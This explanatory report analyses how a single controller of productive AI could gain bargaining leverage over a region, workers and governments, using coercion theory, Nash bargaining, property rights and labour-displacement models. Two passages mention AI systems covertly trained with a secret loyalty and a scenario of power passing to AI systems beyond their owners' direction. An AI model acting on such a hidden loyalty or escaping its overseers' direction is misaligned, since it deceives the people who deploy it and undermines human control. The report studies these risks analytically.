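# How a single owner of advanced AI could gain leverage over everyone else

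## What does it mean to gain leverage by owning productive AI?

Productive AI means AI systems that produce goods and services with little human labour, together with the computers and machines they run on. If such systems came to do most of a society's work, people would depend on whoever controlled the systems for food, medicine and much else, and that person, firm or government might be able to ask for a lot in return. Most of the ideas for analysing this position predate AI and come from sociologists, lawyers and philosophers who were thinking about employers, merchants and robbers.

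Suppose one firm's AI systems run nearly all the farms, clinics and software in a region of two million people. The region's farm managers have retired, its medical school has closed, and its government keeps its records in the firm's programs. The firm asks the regional legislature to repeal a law that lets public auditors inspect the firm's systems. Such requests are common, and the firm has made no threat, but before they vote, the legislators will think about what might happen to the clinics if they refuse.

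### Power, dependence and leverage

The German sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that one party to a social relationship can carry out its will despite resistance. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), Stead and Hobbs borrow from him but define power as an actor's ability to "secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others". The word "including" makes their definition slightly broader. Weber had an actual or potential contest in mind, whereas Stead and Hobbs also count outcomes that nobody contests, such as a legislature repealing an audit law without debate.

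Neither definition explains where power comes from. In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the American sociologist Richard Emerson argued that it comes from the other side's dependence: A's power over B equals B's dependence on A, or $P_{AB} = D_{BA}$. B's dependence rises with how much B wants what A controls and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere. The region depends heavily on the firm for surgery, because patients need it and nobody else nearby can perform it, but hardly depends on the firm for accounting software if another vendor could supply some within a month. Size is not in the equation, so a small company that makes one irreplaceable valve can have more power over the region than a giant retailer with three rivals.

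The equation also holds in the other direction. The firm depends on the region for revenue, land and permission to operate, which gives the region some power over the firm. What matters in a dispute is the gap. Leverage is the ability to change what others do because they would lose more than you if dealings between you ended or turned hostile. To put invented figures on it, say the firm's services are worth 100 a year to the region, net of what it pays, and the region could scrape together substitutes worth 30. A break would cost it 70. The firm earns 10 from the region and could earn 8 by pointing the same computers at customers elsewhere, so a break would cost it 2. (Money is a crude unit here, since part of the region's 70 is people dying of treatable illnesses.)

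Emerson also described how a weaker party can narrow such a gap. It can learn to want less of what the other side supplies, or find another supplier. It can join with others in the same position, so that the stronger party can't get what it wants elsewhere, or it can make itself more valuable to the stronger party. A region that reopened its medical school would find another supplier, though it would wait years for the first graduates.

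### Who controls an AI system?

Owning an AI can mean at least four things: having legal title to it, possessing the computers it runs on, possessing the model's parameters, or being able in practice to give it instructions that it carries out. The parameters are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who wants to run the model must have them. The same party usually has all four, but they can be split among different parties.

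In the invented region, a pension fund and two founders might own the firm's shares, while a cloud company in another country owns the computers. An outside developer keeps the model's parameters on those computers and lets the firm use the model over a network. A dozen people in the firm's operations office type the instructions, and they can close a clinic the same day. The shareholders can replace the management, but that takes weeks. The cloud company can switch everything off but may be unable to redirect a single harvester. The developer can alter or withdraw the model. A thief who copied the parameters could run the model on other machines without any legal right to it.

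Leverage comes from control, so this report uses "controller" to mean the person, firm or government whose instructions the AI systems carry out, whether or not it holds legal title to them. Title still matters a lot because courts and police enforce it, and because it normally carries what economists call residual control rights, the right to decide every use of an asset that no contract or law has settled. But a title-holder who has lost control needs a working court to get it back.

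Control of AI hardware is already concentrated in a few companies. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A firm that legally owns its AI systems may therefore still be vulnerable to its suppliers' leverage. However, these shares do not show that any supplier could direct what a customer's systems do, which takes much more than supplying chips or renting out servers.

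The people who seem to control an AI system may not actually control it. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, describes several ways this might happen in *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the careers advice group 80,000 Hours. Hackers might take over a system, or a developer might train it with a secret loyalty, so that it appears to behave as intended while it furthers the aims of one person or a small group. Hadshar says secret loyalties may become possible as AI improves. If she is right, the region's legislators could be bargaining with directors who do not control the clinics. For what follows, it is enough to assume that the systems obey the firm's directors.

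### Offers, refusals and threats

The firm could back its request with what people would ordinarily call an offer, a refusal to supply or a threat of harm. It could promise to build a children's hospital if the legislature repeals the audit law. It could announce that it will not renew the supply contract when it runs out in March unless the law is repealed. Or it could warn that it will stop the irrigation pumps in the middle of July, whether or not it is under contract.

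They all have the same logical form, though, in which one thing happens if you agree and another if you don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives the example of "your money or your life," which could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. To tell a threat from an offer, we compare the outcome the target likes less with a baseline, which is the situation the target would be in if nobody had made the proposal. If that outcome is worse than the baseline, the proposal is a threat.

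A region that turns down the hospital is where it was before, so the firm made an offer. A region whose pumps stop in July, while a contract to run them is in force, is worse off than it had reason to expect, so the firm made a threat. The contract renewal is harder to classify. If the region refuses the terms, it has no clinics in the spring. Whether that is worse than the baseline depends on which baseline we pick, and philosophers have proposed several.

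The American philosopher Robert Nozick, whose 1969 essay "Coercion" started the modern debate, used the "normal or natural or expected course of events" as his baseline. "Expected" can refer to a prediction or to a duty. If the firm has renewed the contract every year for ten years, everyone predicts another renewal, and the refusal is a threat when measured against that prediction. But if neither side owes the other a new contract once the old one has ended, the refusal leaves the region with everything it was entitled to, and the firm has only made an offer on hard terms.

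Nozick saw that judging a proposal only against what is predicted to happen gives terrible answers. He imagined an owner who regularly beats his slave and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does some task. Compared with what usually happens, that is an offer. Nozick's remedy was to use whichever baseline the target prefers when the predicted and moral baselines differ. The slave prefers the moral baseline, on which nobody beats him, so the proposal is a threat. The firm's refusal also counts as a threat, because the region prefers the predicted baseline, on which its clinics stay open.

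Oddly, the second result implies that a firm that has supplied a region reliably for ten years can threaten it just by stopping, while a firm that never supplied it cannot. The ethics course handout *Coercion* (2026) recounts an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt that raises a similar worry. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, yet he has only made them a poorer offer. Frankfurt preferred a "subtraction" baseline, which is how things would stand without the proposer's intervention. This helps with the merchant, but in the region's case it is unclear how much to subtract. The region would have no clinics if the firm vanished in March, but its medical school might still be open if the firm had never come.

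David Zimmerman's proposal deals with this history more directly. Someone is destitute on an island, and an employer offers them work for a pittance, which looks like an ordinary offer because it is better than starving. But if the employer has been stopping people from building boats, Zimmerman compares the pittance with the life the islander could have had on the mainland, and the offer becomes coercive. So it matters why the region's alternatives disappeared. A firm that bought up rival clinics to close them is like the employer who stopped people from building boats, while a firm whose clinics were so good that patients left the others is not, even though the region depends on the firm just as much in both cases.

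Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987), still the usual starting point, treats a proposal as coercive if it meets two conditions. The target would end up worse off than it ought to be, often because the proposer would violate its rights, and the target has no reasonable choice but to give in. The region clearly meets the second condition. The first depends on what suppliers owe. The refusal is coercive if clinics are like a water supply, which the provider may not cut off at will, but not if they are like other goods. So on Wertheimer's account, the answer may depend on a law that the legislature passed, or failed to pass, years before the dispute.

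All these philosophers presume that a plain refusal is innocent unless something more is shown, but the American legal scholar Robert Hale did not. *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (Hale, 1923) argues that when a government protects property, it forces everyone except the owner to leave the thing alone, even if they would use it peacefully. The owner can choose whether to lift that ban, and other people pay or obey to get it lifted. Hale's examples range from paying five cents for a bag of peanuts to doing disagreeable work for a low wage, and the difference between them is how bad the alternative is. On this view the firm's refusal in March is plainly coercive, because the clinics and machines are there and the law forbids the region to use them.

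Productive AI extends Hale's account because its controller may not need the law to exclude people. Squatters who get inside a factory can run it, but if a clinic's software accepts instructions only from the firm, nobody else can run the clinic, even with a court order.

Hale said that calling an act coercive does not condemn it. He also thought that coercion runs in both directions, since workers can withhold their labour and customers can withhold their money, and what each person earns depends on the relative strength of these powers. By his standard, the legislature also coerces the firm whenever it withholds payment. This definition is too broad to distinguish the peanut seller from the firm that closes the only hospital. *Are markets coercive?* (2026) describes the opposite view, held by many defenders of free markets, that voluntary exchange is non-coercive by definition and coercion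 begins only when someone violates a right. On that view, refusing to renew a contract could not count as coercion if the firm's property rights were sound and it owed the region nothing more, no matter how many patients went untreated in April.

The choice of baseline changes neither the number of untreated patients nor the pressure on the legislators. This is a good reason to define leverage by what each side would lose, separately from who is in the wrong. Claiming that the firm acted coercively, or that the law should have stopped it, does require a baseline.

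Leverage is also broader than coercion. Under Nozick's conditions, as simplified in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the coercer must communicate a claim about what it will do, and the target must find the claim credible and give way partly because of it. Suppose the firm only asks politely for the repeal, and the legislators grant it because they infer what the firm might do if they refuse. By Nozick's conditions the firm has coerced nobody, because it communicated no such claim.

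### From leverage to extreme power concentration

Writers on AI have mostly been concerned with something much larger than one region's audit law. Hadshar describes three routes by which a small number of people might come to make all the important decisions about the future. The first is a power grab, where someone uses AI to seize control of an existing institution, for instance through military systems that obey one official instead of the law. The second is economic. A company or country might become rich enough to influence governments or bypass them, or AI companies might come to pay most of a government's revenue, which would weaken the government's reasons to look after everyone else. The third, which she calls epistemic interference, is that people lose the ability to understand what is happening and to act together against it, perhaps because the AI systems that advise them favour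 the companies that built them. She expects the routes to reinforce one another, reports that the experts she talked to disagree about which matters most, and calls the economic versions "quite speculative".

Stead and Hobbs define extreme AI-driven power concentration as having three parts. AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they use that power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. One of their examples of economic disempowerment resembles the invented case. In it, an actor controls AI infrastructure that governments and industries depend on, and uses this position to dictate terms and resist regulation.

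The firm falls far short of that definition. It has gained power with the help of AI, but two million people who have lost one audit law are not severely disempowered, and the next legislature could pass the law again. Leverage can be worth worrying about even when power is far from extremely concentrated. But even if some controller would have leverage, extreme concentration would not necessarily follow. Someone arguing that it would still has to explain how a series of concessions leads to a position that nobody can reverse.

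Leverage also doesn't require a coup or a crime. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar said she mainly pictures a softer kind of power than robot armies, including deals in which AI-powered organisations give other actors things they want in exchange for not interfering with their plans. Elections still take place in the future she describes. The invented firm would fit into that future. It made a request, it was free to let a contract lapse, and a majority of elected legislators voted for the repeal. With the auditors gone, legislators will know less about the firm the next time it asks for something.

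## How does owning something others need become bargaining power?

In the invented region, the public would lose 70 a year from a break with the firm, and the firm would lose 2. To work out how much the firm could ask for, economists usually use a rule devised by the American mathematician John Nash.

### Dividing the gain from an agreement

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can both gain by cooperating but first have to agree on terms. If they fail, each gets a fallback, which bargaining theorists call the disagreement point. Nash assumed that both people are highly rational, know each other's preferences and bargain equally well. He then set conditions for their settlement. They would not accept terms if other terms were better for both. If their situations were symmetrical, they would gain equally. Removing options they would not have chosen would not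 change their choice. Nash proved that only one rule meets these conditions regardless of the scale used to measure each person's preferences. Under that rule, the two choose the terms that maximize the product of their gains over their fallbacks.

In the notation of the lecture notes *Bargaining Solutions* (2026), party 1 gets $x_1$ and has the fallback $d_1$, party 2 gets $x_2$ and has the fallback $d_2$, and they maximise

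$$(x_1-d_1)(x_2-d_2).$$

Suppose they are dividing a sum of money $V$. The gain from agreement is what they have together beyond their two fallbacks, $G = V-d_1-d_2$. If party 1 takes $g$ of it, party 2 gets $G-g$, and the product is $g(G-g)$. This is zero if either side takes everything, and it peaks at $g=G/2$. So

$$x_1 = d_1+\frac{V-d_1-d_2}{2},$$

and likewise for party 2. Each side gets its fallback plus half of the gain from agreement.

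Suppose the owner of some machines and the people who work with them can produce 100 together. Without a deal, the owner could make 40 and the others 20, so a deal adds 40. If they share that gain equally, the owner gets 60 and the others get 40. Then the owner installs better machines and could make 70 alone. Later, the owner buys the only other workshop in the area and closes it, which cuts what the others could make without a deal from 20 to 5.

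| Owner's fallback | Others' fallback | Gain from agreement | Owner gets | Others get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 70 | 20 | 10 | 75 | 25 |
| 70 | 5 | 25 | 82.5 | 17.5 |

The others have lost more than half of their income, although the two sides together still produce 100. Rearranging the formula shows why. The owner gets $V/2 + (d_1-d_2)/2$, so adding 1 to the owner's fallback or taking 1 from the others' fallback raises the owner's share by a half. An owner can therefore gain leverage by needing others less or by worsening their alternatives.

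These two ways have different limits. Needing others less never lets an owner push them below their own fallback. If the owner's fallback rose to 80 while theirs stayed at 20, there would be no gain left to share, and the others would get 20 with or without a deal. They would fall below 20 only if somebody took away what they could have had elsewhere. Nash's 1950 model leaves this out because he assumed that neither person could affect the other's well-being without consent. His *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended the analysis to situations in which threats can play a role.

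The Indiana University economist Rasmusen explains an even split of the gain by noting that whoever has the bigger share loses more if talks break down, and so has less incentive to be tough. But half is only a benchmark. If the owner bargained better and took three-quarters of the gain in the first row of the table, the overall split would be 70 to 30. If the owner could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it would be close to 80 to 20.

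Poverty also shifts the split towards the owner. Nash's equal division of money profits assumes that each extra unit of money is worth about as much to people as the last, but someone who is hungry values the first 10 far more than the next 10. Suppose the owner and the others are dividing 100, and both have a fallback of zero. If the owner values money in proportion to its amount and the others value it in proportion to its square root, maximising the product of their gains in value gives the owner 67 and the others 33. An equal split therefore probably overstates what people desperate for a deal would get.

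The firm's services are worth 100 a year to the region after payment, and the firm earns 10, so they have 110 to divide. Without a deal, the region would get 30 and the firm 8, so dealing with each other gains them 72 in total. Under Nash's rule, each side gets its fallback plus half of that gain, which would give the region 66 and the firm 44. The firm earns only 10 at present, so it could ask for another 34 a year.

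### What an owner can refuse

Nash took the fallbacks as given, but they often depend on who owns what. The property-rights theory of the firm, which the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart set out in 1986, starts from this point. No contract can cover everything that might happen, so sooner or later people have to renegotiate. If the talks fail, whoever holds the residual control rights over an asset decides what happens to it.

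In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, Hart and Moore (1990) reduced these rights to one, the right to exclude others from using the asset. The owner of a machine decides who works on it, and the owner of an insurance company's client list decides who sees it. Robert Hale considered this right coercive. Hart and Moore studied how it affects people's behaviour before any dispute begins.

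In one example, a tycoon would pay 240 for gourmet meals on a yacht. A chef can cook them only if he first spends 100 learning a cuisine that is of no use to him elsewhere, and his pay can't be fixed in advance. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later have to bargain with both the skipper and the tycoon. An equal three-way split would give him 80, which is less than he spent, so he never learns the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper has no part in the bargaining because other skippers are easy to find. The chef then expects half, or 120, so he learns the cuisine.

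A strong bargaining position can be bad for its holder. The skipper-owner can claim a third of the gains but ends up with nothing because there are no gains to share. Grossman and Hart concluded more generally that giving an asset to one party strengthens that party's reasons to invest and weakens the other's. An owner who depends on other people's effort therefore has a reason to leave them a decent share, or even to let them own the asset, but that reason fades if the owner's machines can do the chef's job.

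Owning a thing also gives some control over people. Hart and Moore point out that workers who will need a machine next year act partly in its owner's interest this year, because they will be bargaining with the owner. An employer can also exclude workers one at a time, whereas an outside customer can only stop dealing with the whole business. In the region, a hospital director who expects to ask the firm for more operating time in the spring has a reason to stay quiet about the audit law in the autumn, without the firm having to ask her.

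The same reasoning applies to investment in alternatives. Suppose the region reopened its medical school and raised its fallback from 30 to 50. Under Nash's rule, the region's share would rise by 10 a year, even if the firm's clinics kept treating every patient. The school might be worth paying for just to strengthen the region's bargaining position, though in terms of total output it would waste good doctors.

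The theory has a gap when applied to a company. Holmström (1999) argued in *The Firm as a Subeconomy* that Hart and Moore's model, taken literally, explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do. The yacht has one owner who decides alone, whereas an AI company has directors, engineers and shareholders. Treating the company as a single bargainer assumes that somebody can make all of them stick to a refusal.

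### How rival owners change the split

Hart and Moore used the Shapley value, a rule devised by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, to divide output among more than two parties. If the parties entered an empty workshop one at a time, each would add some amount of output, depending on who was already there. A party's share is the average amount it would add across every possible order of arrival.

Take a worker who can produce 1 with any one machine, and let each machine have a different owner. With only one owner, whoever arrives second completes the pair and adds 1, so each gets 1/2. With two owners there are six orders of arrival. The worker adds nothing in the two orders where she comes first, because there is no machine yet, and she adds 1 in the other four. Her share is 4/6, or 2/3, and the owners get 1/6 each. With $n$ owners she comes first with probability $1/(n+1)$, so her share is

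$$1-\frac{1}{n+1}=\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

Ten owners would leave her with 10/11 and get 1/110 each.

If the two owners merged, her share would fall from 2/3 to 1/2, although the machines and her skill had not changed. If there were one machine and ten workers, any of whom could run it, the owner would get 10/11 and each worker 1/110. A single controller of productive AI that dealt with many interchangeable people would be in a position like that owner's.

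The Shapley value gives rival owners more than they would get in an ordinary bidding war. There, each of two owners would keep raising its offer, since a small share is better than none, until the worker kept nearly everything. So two owners might be enough to protect her, provided they compete and can both supply what she needs. Adding a second supplier matters far more than adding a tenth, but how many suppliers AI development will leave is a separate question.

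### When machines hold what workers know

Many workers are hard to replace because of what they know. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, because much useful knowledge is local and hard to write down. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask whether this argument still holds if transformative AI can record such knowledge and act on it. They define transformative AI as systems that can do all the cognitive work that humans can.

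Hart and Moore's theory can be applied to a café company whose headquarters deals with two local managers. The parties share what they produce by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds across all the orders in which they could arrive. A manager can put effort into learning what her neighbourhood likes to eat. If she owns the café, this effort also raises her fallback, which is what she could earn alone. She arrives before headquarters in half of the orders, so half of her fallback goes into her share, however many other managers there are. If headquarters owns the café, her fallback is zero because she can't carry on alone.

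Brynjolfsson and Hitzig show that she should own the café as long as the knowledge stays in her head, which is Hayek's conclusion expressed in terms of property rights. The café is worthless without what she knows, so if headquarters owned it, headquarters would have no extra reason to invest and she would have less.

Now suppose that software records what she knows, and headquarters can own the record along with the café. Central ownership then produces more in total if

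$$\lambda > 1+3\alpha.$$

Here $\lambda$ measures how much more a manager's extra effort yields when headquarters directs both cafés together, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of that effort's yield that she could realise without headquarters. If she could realise half of it, central ownership is better whenever coordination makes her effort at least 2.5 times as productive. If she could realise only a tenth, 1.3 times is enough. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership can also be better below these thresholds.

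Headquarters may also be unable to keep track of everything. With $N$ managers, and a headquarters that can handle only $K$ cafés at once, the condition becomes

$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1+\frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right).$$

With 100 cafés and an $\alpha$ of 0.1, coordination has to multiply the yield of effort by 11 if headquarters can handle ten cafés, but only by 1.1 if it can handle all of them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise $K$, the number of cafés headquarters can handle, because it can take in far more information at once than any manager.

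However, these conditions determine only which arrangement produces most, and a more productive arrangement can still leave the managers worse off. In the model, the parties choose the owner together at the start, so a manager could in principle hold out for a good price before giving up her knowledge. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, give a reason to doubt that she would get one. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero, and most of its value goes to whoever can gather and process it on a large scale. They want journalists, researchers and other producers of information to bargain as groups. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model rules this out by assuming that managers can't form a coalition without headquarters.

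Recording knowledge could change both fallbacks in the table at once. A café company that makes 40 without its experienced manager might make 70 with a newcomer and good software. The manager could have earned 20 at a rival café, but if the rival has similar software, her experience might bring her only 5. Her share would fall from 40 to 17.5 without anyone setting out to damage her alternatives.

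Brynjolfsson and Hitzig offer some early evidence that information technology centralises decisions. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores by satellite to headquarters, where central staff decided what each store would stock. The four largest firms' share of US retailing rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. This evidence fits their argument, but most of it is older than today's AI, and many things besides computers helped big retailers grow. It also concerns the size of firms and the discretion of managers, and contains little information about how firms divided their earnings.

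In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply written for the same volume, the economist Avi Goldfarb objects that the knowledge could just as well flow outwards. In a franchise, the hard-to-copy skills in marketing and supply chains are often found at headquarters, while much of the local routine is already in a manual. A restaurant owner with capable AI could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain, which would improve her fallback. Goldfarb expects AI to spread quickly, as the internet did, and notes that 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024.

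This is a good objection to the claim that AI must favour headquarters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can move outwards, but think the centre still has the advantage where decisions depend heavily on one another. Their answer does not settle the matter, because nobody has measured $\lambda$ or $\alpha$ for an economy run by AI. But if Goldfarb's restaurant owner rents her AI from a single developer, she depends on that developer much as she would on a headquarters. Goldfarb says that several competing models would limit what developers could do with their position, and that open models would limit them further.

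A second reply comes from cpwalker, a blogger who works in legal AI. *Context Engineering* argues that the model treats recording knowledge as all-or-nothing, free and lossless. If a young company accepted risky contracts to win its first customers, an AI trained on those contracts would learn that the risky terms are normal. Someone who was there has to say which contracts it should ignore, so that person keeps some bargaining power. cpwalker concedes that the argument fails if training can capture experts' fast-changing judgement as well as their stable knowledge.

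Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) anticipated some of this in slides for a September 2025 workshop on transformative AI. They agree that there are limits to what machines can record, but object that this "fights the premise of the workshop". That seems a fair defence of their reasoning, but it means we can learn little from their conclusion about the years before such systems exist, when cpwalker's costs may be large. A simpler two-party version in the slides also supports a weaker conclusion about the end point. In that version, once knowledge can change hands, the better owner depends on whose investment matters more, and that could still be the local manager.

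### When a large owner has little power

Central ownership could produce enormous firms. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, a Google DeepMind paper, model why firms stop growing. A bigger firm can divide its work more finely, but it loses more whenever people have to pass the work on. In their worked example the best size for a firm is

$$\frac{1.75}{1-c}-1,$$

where $c$ measures how well its members coordinate. For ordinary workers $c$ is 0.75, which gives a firm of six people. At 0.99 the best size would be 174, and above 1 there is no best size, because every additional member makes the others more productive. If AI systems crossed that line, a giant firm could quickly replace many small ones.

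Even so, the giant in their model makes no profit. Anyone can start a firm and run as many copies of the AI as they like for the cost of the computing, so an owner who raised prices would lose the market to a newcomer. So a firm can be huge without having any bargaining power. But the model assumes free entry, so we can't rely on this result when a controller refuses to let others run its systems.

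The need to sell widely would give buyers some protection from such a controller, but only if it had to charge everyone the same price. In the small market from the same example, buyers would use 200 units if they were free and none at a price of 0.3. A single seller with negligible costs and one price for everyone would earn the most by charging 0.15. It would sell 100 units and earn 15. The buyers would get benefits worth 7.5 more than they paid, and another 7.5 in benefits would be lost because the remaining customers were priced out. If the seller could charge each buyer the most that buyer would pay, it would supply all 200 units and capture the full benefit of 30.

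Fixed costs can make a seller more dependent on its customers than its size suggests. For example, an AI firm that earns 10 a year from each of 100 regions and spends a fixed 900 a year on data centres would make a profit of 100. Losing one region would cut that profit to 90, and losing ten would wipe it out. As long as the firm wants the regions' money, it has a strong position when bargaining with any one of them but a weak position if they all bargain together. A controller whose systems already made whatever it wanted would have a strong fallback even if nobody bought anything.

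Governments could also limit prices, which would change the split directly but work only if the owner still got more than its fallback. In the last row of the table, the owner gets 82.5. If a rule capped its share at 75, the others would get 25, and the owner would still prefer the deal to its fallback of 70. If the cap were 60, the owner would do better to keep the machines to itself, leaving the others with 5. For this kind of reason, regulators of water and electricity networks usually combine price limits with a duty to supply. The rule would also have to cover conditions other than price, or the owner could accept the lower price and ask for a favour in return.

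Other laws change what each side can fall back on if they don't reach a deal. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention merger control, which in the Shapley example keeps two owners from becoming one, and rules that let people take their data to a competitor. They also mention professional licensing, which can reserve some decisions for doctors and pilots even if a machine could make them.

A person can have a large income from an asset without having power over the people who need it. Hart and Moore distinguish the right to an asset's profits from the right to control it. Someone with non-voting shares in the region's firm might grow very rich but have no say in whether a single clinic stays open. The operations staff who type the instructions can open or close clinics without earning a large income from the firm.

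A controller can also exchange leverage for income. The region's firm earns 10 and could, by Nash's rule, earn 44. If it raised its price by the full 34, each side would lose 36 in a break. By this measure the firm would have turned all its leverage into income, and it would have to give back some of the money to get the audit law repealed. (The region's loss would still include untreated patients, so in practice some leverage would probably remain.) If the firm keeps its price low, the region would still lose 70 in a break and the firm 2, so the firm can ask for the repeal instead of the money. A low price is therefore poor evidence that a supplier lacks leverage.

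Income can also buy influence over people who do not depend on the controller. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research suggesting that US policy follows the views of economic elites and organised interests more closely than those of average citizens, and they expect concentrated profits to pay for more lobbying. A rich firm that supplied nothing to the region could still pay for a campaign against the region's audit law, but legislators could turn that firm down without worrying about the clinics.

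## What happens to people's bargaining position when their labour is no longer needed?

So far the region's two million people have bargained with the firm as one party, through their legislature. Legislators have reason to listen to them because they vote, but also because the government needs them to pay taxes, run its offices and police its streets, and employers need them to work. Several writers argue that if machines could do all this, most people could no longer cause trouble by refusing, and would lose much of their say in how governments and owners treat them.

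### What people can refuse to do

Suppose a hospital pays a nurse 80 a day for work that brings in 120. If she walks out and the hospital needs thirty days to replace her, it loses 40 a day, or 1,200 in total, so it has a reason to listen to her. If a machine could take over her work tomorrow for 80 a day, the hospital would lose nothing when she walked out. If the machine cost 100 a day, she could hold out for a raise of at most 20 a day. Her position weakens as soon as the hospital could use the machine, even if she keeps her job.

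In *These Parchment Barriers* (2026), Dean Ball argues that political and military power has always rested on labour. Rulers used force through soldiers, police and officials, and paid for it by taxing what other people earned or produced, so they needed many people to cooperate. Ball thinks this dependence may soon end, because autonomous systems could replace soldiers and police, data centres could bring in the revenue, and software could run much of the bureaucracy. He leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team but writes that the views are his own.

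*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how human security forces restrain a government. Soldiers may overthrow a government that harms the population they come from, or stand aside while others overthrow it. Individual officers can also refuse an order. For example, a governor who wants 1,000 police officers to clear a square by force may never give the order if she expects 300 to refuse and the rest to waver when they see it. She would not have this worry if she had 1,000 obedient machines instead.

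Rich countries get most of their tax revenue from labour income (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026). In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) build on this fact, arguing that powerful actors look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten their hold on power by voting or revolting. A state builds schools because educated people produce more. Technology companies do their engineers' laundry because the engineers could leave for a competitor. If AI did the work, this spending would bring no return, and Drago and Laine expect it to disappear. They call this the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" that many researchers believe afflicts countries rich in oil or minerals.

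People would lose all their leverage only if a ruler no longer needed them in any role. A ruler who got revenue from data centres but relied on human soldiers would have to keep those soldiers content. If the soldiers were robots but the only revenue came from taxes on wages, the ruler would have to keep people working.

Earlier technologies also changed who could refuse. Drago and Laine retell an example from *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 article by McInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so the small elite who could fight with it in chariots dominated the battlefield. When iron allowed armies to arm much of the population, massed infantry took over, and power and wealth spread more widely. Obedient machines could shift power back to a few. One ancient example can only show that such shifts are possible, because much else changed over those centuries.

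### Who gains what people lose

Ball worries about any person, company or government that could dominate everyone else. He wants a balance of power, but he doesn't want power spread as widely as possible, because then any malicious individual could harm millions. He still wants individuals to keep broad access to AI, and the law to strengthen individuals and small organisations where it can. Drago and Laine expect the gains to go to states, AI companies and the owners of land, energy and chips, all of which humans will probably control for at least a while.

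Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose power even if no one seeks it. Companies that insist on close human oversight would lose business to companies that let AI systems decide, and governments would face similar pressure from rival governments. Much of the power might eventually pass to the AI systems, leaving even their owners unable to direct what happens, which is different from a controller gaining leverage.

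The competitive pressure matters even if the systems stay obedient. Drago and Laine suggest that a state that taxed AI to pay everyone an income could fall behind states that spent the money on more AI. As we saw earlier, two machine owners who both need a worker will bid up her share, but they have no reason to bid for someone neither of them needs. A controller without rivals could be generous without falling behind, but nothing would force it to be.

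*Why do we need social singularity? (2026)*, a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technical progress. This is a weakness because if progress stalled while machines still could not repair power lines or guard a palace, the people who did those jobs would keep their leverage and might use it on behalf of others.

### A smaller share can be a larger income

People could lose their leverage as workers without becoming poorer. In *We Won’t be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo models the long run after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, which he defines as knowing how to turn computing power into every kind of useful work. He assumes that computing power keeps growing and that markets are competitive, so that everyone earns what they add to output.

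He divides work into two kinds. "Bottleneck" work, such as producing food or energy, has to expand if the economy is to keep growing. "Supplementary" work, such as hospitality or live performance, can stay fixed while everything else grows. Restrepo shows that machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, because otherwise a fixed number of people would hold back the whole economy. If all work is of this kind, total output becomes

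$$Y = A(Q+H),$$

where $Q$ is the economy's computing power, $H$ is the computing power it would take to replicate everyone's work, and $A$ is the output from each unit of computing power. A person earns $A$ times the computing power needed to replace them. The nurse faced the same kind of limit, since she could not hold out for more than the machine would cost.

If $A$ is 1 and $H$ is 50, more computing power has the following effect.

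| Output from computing power | Total wages | Total output | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| 450 | 50 | 500 | 10% |
| 4,950 | 50 | 5,000 | 1% |

Labour's share falls towards zero although nobody takes a pay cut. Restrepo also proves that total wages would be no lower than before AGI. Suppose workers earned 40 in total before AGI, and a tenth of them now moved to a zone without AI and went back to the old methods. They would produce 4 there. A competitive economy already allocates workers so that no such move would raise output, which means this tenth of workers must already add, and earn, at least 4.

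This result applies to workers as a group. A surgeon who earns a lot because few people can operate would lose that premium once machines could operate too. The proof also assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources, but the zone without AI would need land. A family that could grow food worth 30 on a plot could not afford to farm it if a data-centre operator would pay 35 in rent. Restrepo replies that AI would also expand the supply of things like energy, and that income from wages and land together would still rise. That would help people who own land. If a single controller owned the land as well as the computers, people would have nowhere to set up the zone, and the proof would no longer guarantee that their wages stayed at or above the old level.

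Even with good wages, workers would have little to bargain with. Today production needs both people and machines, so a general strike would stop almost everything. In the bottom row of the table, a general strike would reduce output by only 50 out of 5,000, or 1%. Workers in Restrepo's model could be richer than their grandparents, yet a threat by all of them to stop working would worry almost no one.

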